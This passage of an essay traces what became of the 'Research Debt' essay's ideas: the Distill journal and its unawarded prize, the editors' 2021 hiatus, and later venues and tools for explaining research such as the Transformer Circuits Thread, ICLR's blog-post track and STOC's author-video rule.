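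Lipton and Steinhardt's paper bears on one of the essay's weaker claims. Olah and Carter doubted that most good researchers are driven by a wish to make their work look difficult. But an experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth, even when they are hard to follow. A good researcher might therefore write obscurely to get a paper accepted, without wishing to show off. Lipton and Steinhardt also list some possible objections to demanding cleaner papers from everyone, including the idea that some researchers might produce results while others distil them. Olah and Carter proposed something similar as a remedy.

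Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues, who organised a blog-post track at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, also pursued similar aims without citing the essay. Their track, described in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, invited posts that distil and discuss papers from earlier years of the conference, and had reviewers assess them. They thought Distill's intricate visualisations were daunting for most authors, and asked for simple, mostly static pages to avoid its standard of more than 100 hours per article. Their objection resembled the junior academic's on Hacker News, but they kept the idea of giving formal credit for explanation.

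The essay's vocabulary caught on most visibly among people who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, has a topic page called *Distillation & Pedagogy* for posts that explain existing work. More than half of the page, which Raemon last edited in August 2020, is a quotation from "Research Debt". The posts listed there include a "Call For Distillers" and explanations of several difficult research programmes.

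In March 2022, Lizka recommended the essay to effective altruists in the post *Distillation and research debt* (Lizka, 2022). Lizka reported often sharing the essay and using its terms, and encouraged readers to post summaries and consider distillation as a career. Lizka defined distillation in the same words as the Alignment Forum's page, as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. That definition leaves out Olah and Carter's more ambitious claim that a good explanation often changes the idea itself. The looser meaning probably helped the term spread, since it covers ordinary summaries, which people can write in an afternoon and post without a journal's approval.

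Hamidah Oderinwale takes up the older, more demanding version in the 2025 Topos Institute essay, which quotes Olah and Carter's definition of research debt and uses Distill as its main example, though it misdates the launch to 2018. Oderinwale proposes "cognitive compilers", tools that would translate technical research into more accessible forms, much as a compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run. Oderinwale also calls for institutions to change how they measure research. They could compare an explanation's citations with those of other explanations, rather than with those of papers that introduce new methods, and count how often people reuse its diagrams or code.

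## Did the prize and the journal win recognition for explaining research?

Oderinwale's proposals depend on institutions changing how they judge researchers, whereas the Distill Prize needed only money and judges. According to Distill's page about the prize, the initial endowment was $125,000, enough for twelve awards of $10,000. Olah and Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 each. Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and DeepMind gave the remaining $75,000, but their individual shares don't seem to be public.

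The awards were to begin in 2018, and each year's awards would honour work done before 1 January of that year. The number of winners would depend on the amount of outstanding work, so the money might have lasted three years or as long as twelve. The organisers hoped to decide by the end of February each year. Anyone could nominate a candidate by email, but not themselves, and having published in the journal was to give no advantage.

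### Why a funder worried about AI risk paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also handled the prize's logistics, counted its contribution to the prize as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, though the connection was indirect. It expected that a culture of fully understanding machine-learning systems would make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to get to know researchers who could think and write clearly about these systems, since they might be more open to doing the same about the risks. Clear explanation might eventually make machine learning more interpretable too, but Open Philanthropy wrote that this was "not a major consideration".

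On the grant page, Open Philanthropy also estimated what would have happened without its money. It thought there was a 60% chance that someone would run the prize equally well, a 30% chance that someone would run it less well, and a 10% chance that it would not go ahead. It therefore expected that its grant would probably make no difference to the prize, and funded it for the 40% chance that it would. The page has no estimate of how likely the prize was to stall even with the grant, which turned out to be the more important risk.

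In August 2018, more than five months after the February target, Distill's editors reported that they had not yet awarded the first prize. They had received 59 submissions. Several were lecture series with many hours of content, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to evaluate. Open Philanthropy's help with logistics could not solve that problem. The editors admitted that perfectionism had also slowed them down, and they now aimed to award the prize by Thanksgiving, in late November. They wrote about the delay as their own, although the prize was legally separate from the journal.

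There appears to be no public record that anyone ever won the prize, or of what became of the money. No winner was listed on the prize's page in September 2026, and Distill's home page still advertised "$10,000 Prizes" in November. Someone may have received an award without a surviving announcement, but a prize can raise the standing of explanation only if people hear who won it. On the available evidence, this one did very little for recognition.

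Awarding the prize promptly would not have added much financial incentive either. One $10,000 prize averages about $170 for each of the 59 submissions, for work that may have taken 100 hours or more. The prestige of winning might have been worth more to a young researcher than the money, which is another reason the delay mattered.

### A small journal with many readers

The journal has a much better record than the prize. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index. They called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to influential papers. With only 12 papers, one or two very popular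 ones could also account for much of the average.

Some of the articles support the claim in "Research Debt" that explaining an idea can change it. The editors' favourite example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a training method in which each adjustment to a model carries over some of the previous one. Specialists had a mathematical way of looking at momentum that many practitioners didn't know. Goh turned it into an interactive diagram and, according to the editors, discovered gaps in his own understanding while building the diagram.

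Other articles came close to what Nielsen had hoped for at the launch. They linked their diagrams to notebooks, documents containing code that readers could run and change in a browser, so a reader could go from reading about an experiment to trying a new one in minutes. More than 6,000 people opened a notebook, which is a large number for a paper's code, though only about 3% of those who viewed the articles.

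Carter and Olah wanted explanations to count when universities hire and promote. None of these figures measures that, and the editors reported no case of a Distill article helping its author in this way. The editors also wanted Distill to be seen as a primary academic publication, not as the home of blog posts accompanying arXiv papers, so they would consider only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere. This meant a researcher couldn't publish a result at a conference and then just send Distill a version that was easier to read.

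### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said might become indefinite, and it did. In their editorial, they described the journal as an adapter between traditional and online publishing, meant to earn ordinary academic credit for unusual work. After four years, they wrote, "we no longer believe this theory of impact."

Distill's editors had come to think that a journal like theirs made little difference to how seriously most institutions took such work, because the more liberal ones would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared and the more conservative ones were not swayed by the journal. They also now thought the main bottleneck was the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills these articles required, and no longer the lack of a venue.

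In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah went further, saying that only a small group of institutions was flexible enough to care about such work but traditional enough to need a journal's approval first. Olah also doubted that ordinary academic credit could ever be enough. If a tutorial counts as one paper but takes five times the effort, few people will write one for the sake of their careers. Olah thought those who did write them were strongly self-motivated, and that it was hard to create an incentive large enough to attract many more.

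Olah's career fits this account. A university once encouraged Olah, who had neither a doctorate nor an undergraduate degree, to apply for a professorship. Some institutions evidently judge the work itself, but Olah was already one of the best-known explainers in the field. A graduate student with one excellent blog post could not count on the same treatment.

The editors knew the journal better than anyone, but nobody seems to have tested their judgment. That would require following the careers of people who published in Distill and of a comparison group, such as researchers who published equally good explanations on their own sites. The editors were also more likely to hear from people who had decided to write for Distill than from those who had decided against it. They would not have heard from the junior academic on Hacker News who planned to steer students away from the journal. Distill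 also published so few articles that many hiring committees had probably never had to decide how much one should count.

Effort and reward are also harder to separate than the editorial suggests, because authors care roughly about how much credit they earn per hour of work. If a Distill article counts as one paper but takes twice as long, as Greydanus estimates, its author earns half the usual credit per hour. By Olah's figure, the author earns a fifth. Even if the editors had won full recognition for these articles, their authors could still have been worse off than if they had written ordinary papers. The diagnosis in "Research Debt" is therefore incomplete, though not wrong. Explanations would have to earn more credit than ordinary papers or take less time to produce.

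Greydanus says in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that the article required a lot of background reading and whiteboard work, and that it meant deleting the whole draft and starting again a couple of times. Greydanus found the process sometimes painful but thought it made for a better researcher. Olah and other editors also spent a lot of time teaching Greydanus the necessary skills. The journal had already removed its mentoring policy in 2018 because the editors could not keep up with it, so some mentoring evidently continued without the policy.

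### The cost to the editors

The 2021 editorial, which Greydanus helped draft, says this help wore the editors out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. Their advice often came too late, after an author had settled the foundations of a piece. Many authors had not realised how much effort publication would take.

The editors' help could also amount to co-authorship, and some authors offered them that credit. Accepting would have rewarded the editor fairly, but an editor who is an author can't also judge the article independently. Accepting would also have increased the number of articles by editors, which critics such as Anderson already held against the journal. For this reason, the editors held back several articles of their own that they thought readers would have found valuable and that a blogger would simply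 have posted.

Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals, including their double role as coaches and judges, and partly on standards that nobody could meet in their spare time. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal. They considered handing Distill to someone else but decided they would rather preserve it than dilute it. They also worried that Distill was discouraging others from starting something better.

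Yet being a journal had helped somewhat. Olah told 80,000 Hours that it gave the editors "a little bit of credibility" for experiments in publishing. In one, they asked researchers to write articles discussing a controversial paper instead of reviewing it in the usual way. Some contributors spent months on what were in effect reviews, presumably because they would get public credit for them. This is in tension with the doubt expressed in the editorial that Distill's value came from its status as a journal. It also gives the original theory a little support, since people did more of a neglected kind of work when it counted as a publication.

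### What replaced it

In 2021 the editors expected most such articles to appear on their own websites. They cited an article that David Ha and collaborators had published using the Distill template, on a site that belonged to no single author or institution. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the most prominent successor, follows only part of that model. On this site, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish attempts to work out what happens inside language models. It takes inspiration from Distill's Circuits thread, a series on the inner workings of image-recognition networks that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and favours interactive articles for the same reasons.

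The site was still publishing in June 2026, and other researchers cite it much as they would a journal. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, builds on a 2025 article from the site by Carter, Olah and others. So an article that emphasises explanation can earn recognition from other researchers without appearing in a journal. But Anthropic pays these authors to do research, and they don't need a university to give them credit for their articles. The site also belongs to one company, an arrangement Olah criticised in 2017 for excluding outsiders.

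Nick Cammarata, another of the editorial's drafters, published the 65-minute essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in the same way, on its own website, in 2026. In it, Cammarata argues that he and his co-writers, including Olah and Carter, misinterpreted the evidence in a well-known 2020 Distill article. The article had suggested that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Its example was a car detector that appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, and Cammarata writes that this was the only such circuit the team ever showed. If Cammarata is right, an unusually clear article helped convince much of a field of a mistake.

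The Distill template has also outlived the journal. *Bringing paper to life*, a guide to a newer template on the AI platform Hugging Face, credits Distill as its inspiration and says authors don't need to know web programming. ICLR's blog-post track uses a page layout named "distill", according to the 2026 instructions in ICLR's *A more open process*.

ICLR's blogpost track is the closest thing to a continuing test of Distill's original idea. Bubeck and colleagues thought Distill's reach was limited because it had no big conference attached, a different explanation from the one its editors later gave. Their track began in 2022 and was limited to posts about earlier ICLR papers. By 2026 ICLR was also inviting new perspectives on existing concepts and accounts of ideas that hadn't worked, and contributors could present accepted posts as posters at the conference. According to ICLR's *Announcing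 Accepted Blogposts*, the 2025 track received 96 submissions and accepted 48, four times as many as Distill published in its first two years.

However, the organisers both attached the posts to a major conference and asked for much simpler articles than Distill's, and either change could explain the numbers. Plenty of researchers do seem willing to write explanations when the work is manageable and brings some professional credit. How much that credit helps in a job application is still unclear. The 2026 call repeats the original complaint that blog posts get less recognition than standard papers and that the incentives to write them are "largely personal".

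The technical obstacles that Carter and Olah described in 2017 have also shrunk. Distill's editors complained in the hiatus editorial that arXiv supported only PDFs, but arXiv has since begun offering papers as web pages (Frankston, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024). In November 2025 TMLR, an established machine-learning journal, announced "Beyond PDF", a format that allows interactive figures and videos. Its editors had been considering the idea since 2022. An author can now publish an interactive article in a conventional journal, which was half of Distill's purpose.

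AI is reducing the other half of the problem, the programming. Simon Willison, a software developer, had the chatbot Claude build animated demonstrations of common sorting algorithms from a few short prompts. He then had a second model check the demonstration of Timsort, Python's built-in sorting method, and it flagged the code as a simplified version. A reader learning about Timsort probably can't catch such a fault, though an expert can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the new animation tools, human and AI, to "tractors", and his own chalk and typing to an ox-drawn plough. The tools should save authors many hours on diagrams, but they may save less of the time spent deciding what to say, as Greydanus did at the whiteboard.

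### Explanation as an entry requirement

AI has also given one conference a new reason to care whether authors can explain their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The committee also feared a sharp rise in submissions, and its public list has 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

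An author must appear in the video and explain the results, the main ideas behind the proofs and why the work matters, usually in 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that plain recordings are fine and that production quality won't count. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

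Neither STOC document mentions Distill or research debt, but the rule applies an idea from Olah and Carter's essay, that people who can't explain something well often don't fully understand it. The rule also creates a stronger incentive than Distill could, because STOC requires a modest amount of extra work from every author and rejects papers submitted without it, whereas Distill rewarded the few authors willing to do a great deal. The rule may disadvantage a nervous speaker who understands the proof perfectly, and the committee calls its new rules experiments.

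The videos will do little to reduce research debt, because STOC will show them only to reviewers. If each of the 1,665 papers comes with a video of the recommended length, authors will have recorded about 555 to 830 hours of explanation that no student or colleague can watch. Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC had asked authors for public videos since 2020, at first because of the pandemic, but dropped them at the last moment in 2026 and promised to record the talks instead. Four months after the conference, only the first day's recordings seemed to be online. Huiberts, who usually spends half a week on such a video, posted one independently. People watched it for 41 hours in total, which Huiberts reckons is equivalent to giving the whole talk to 114 people.
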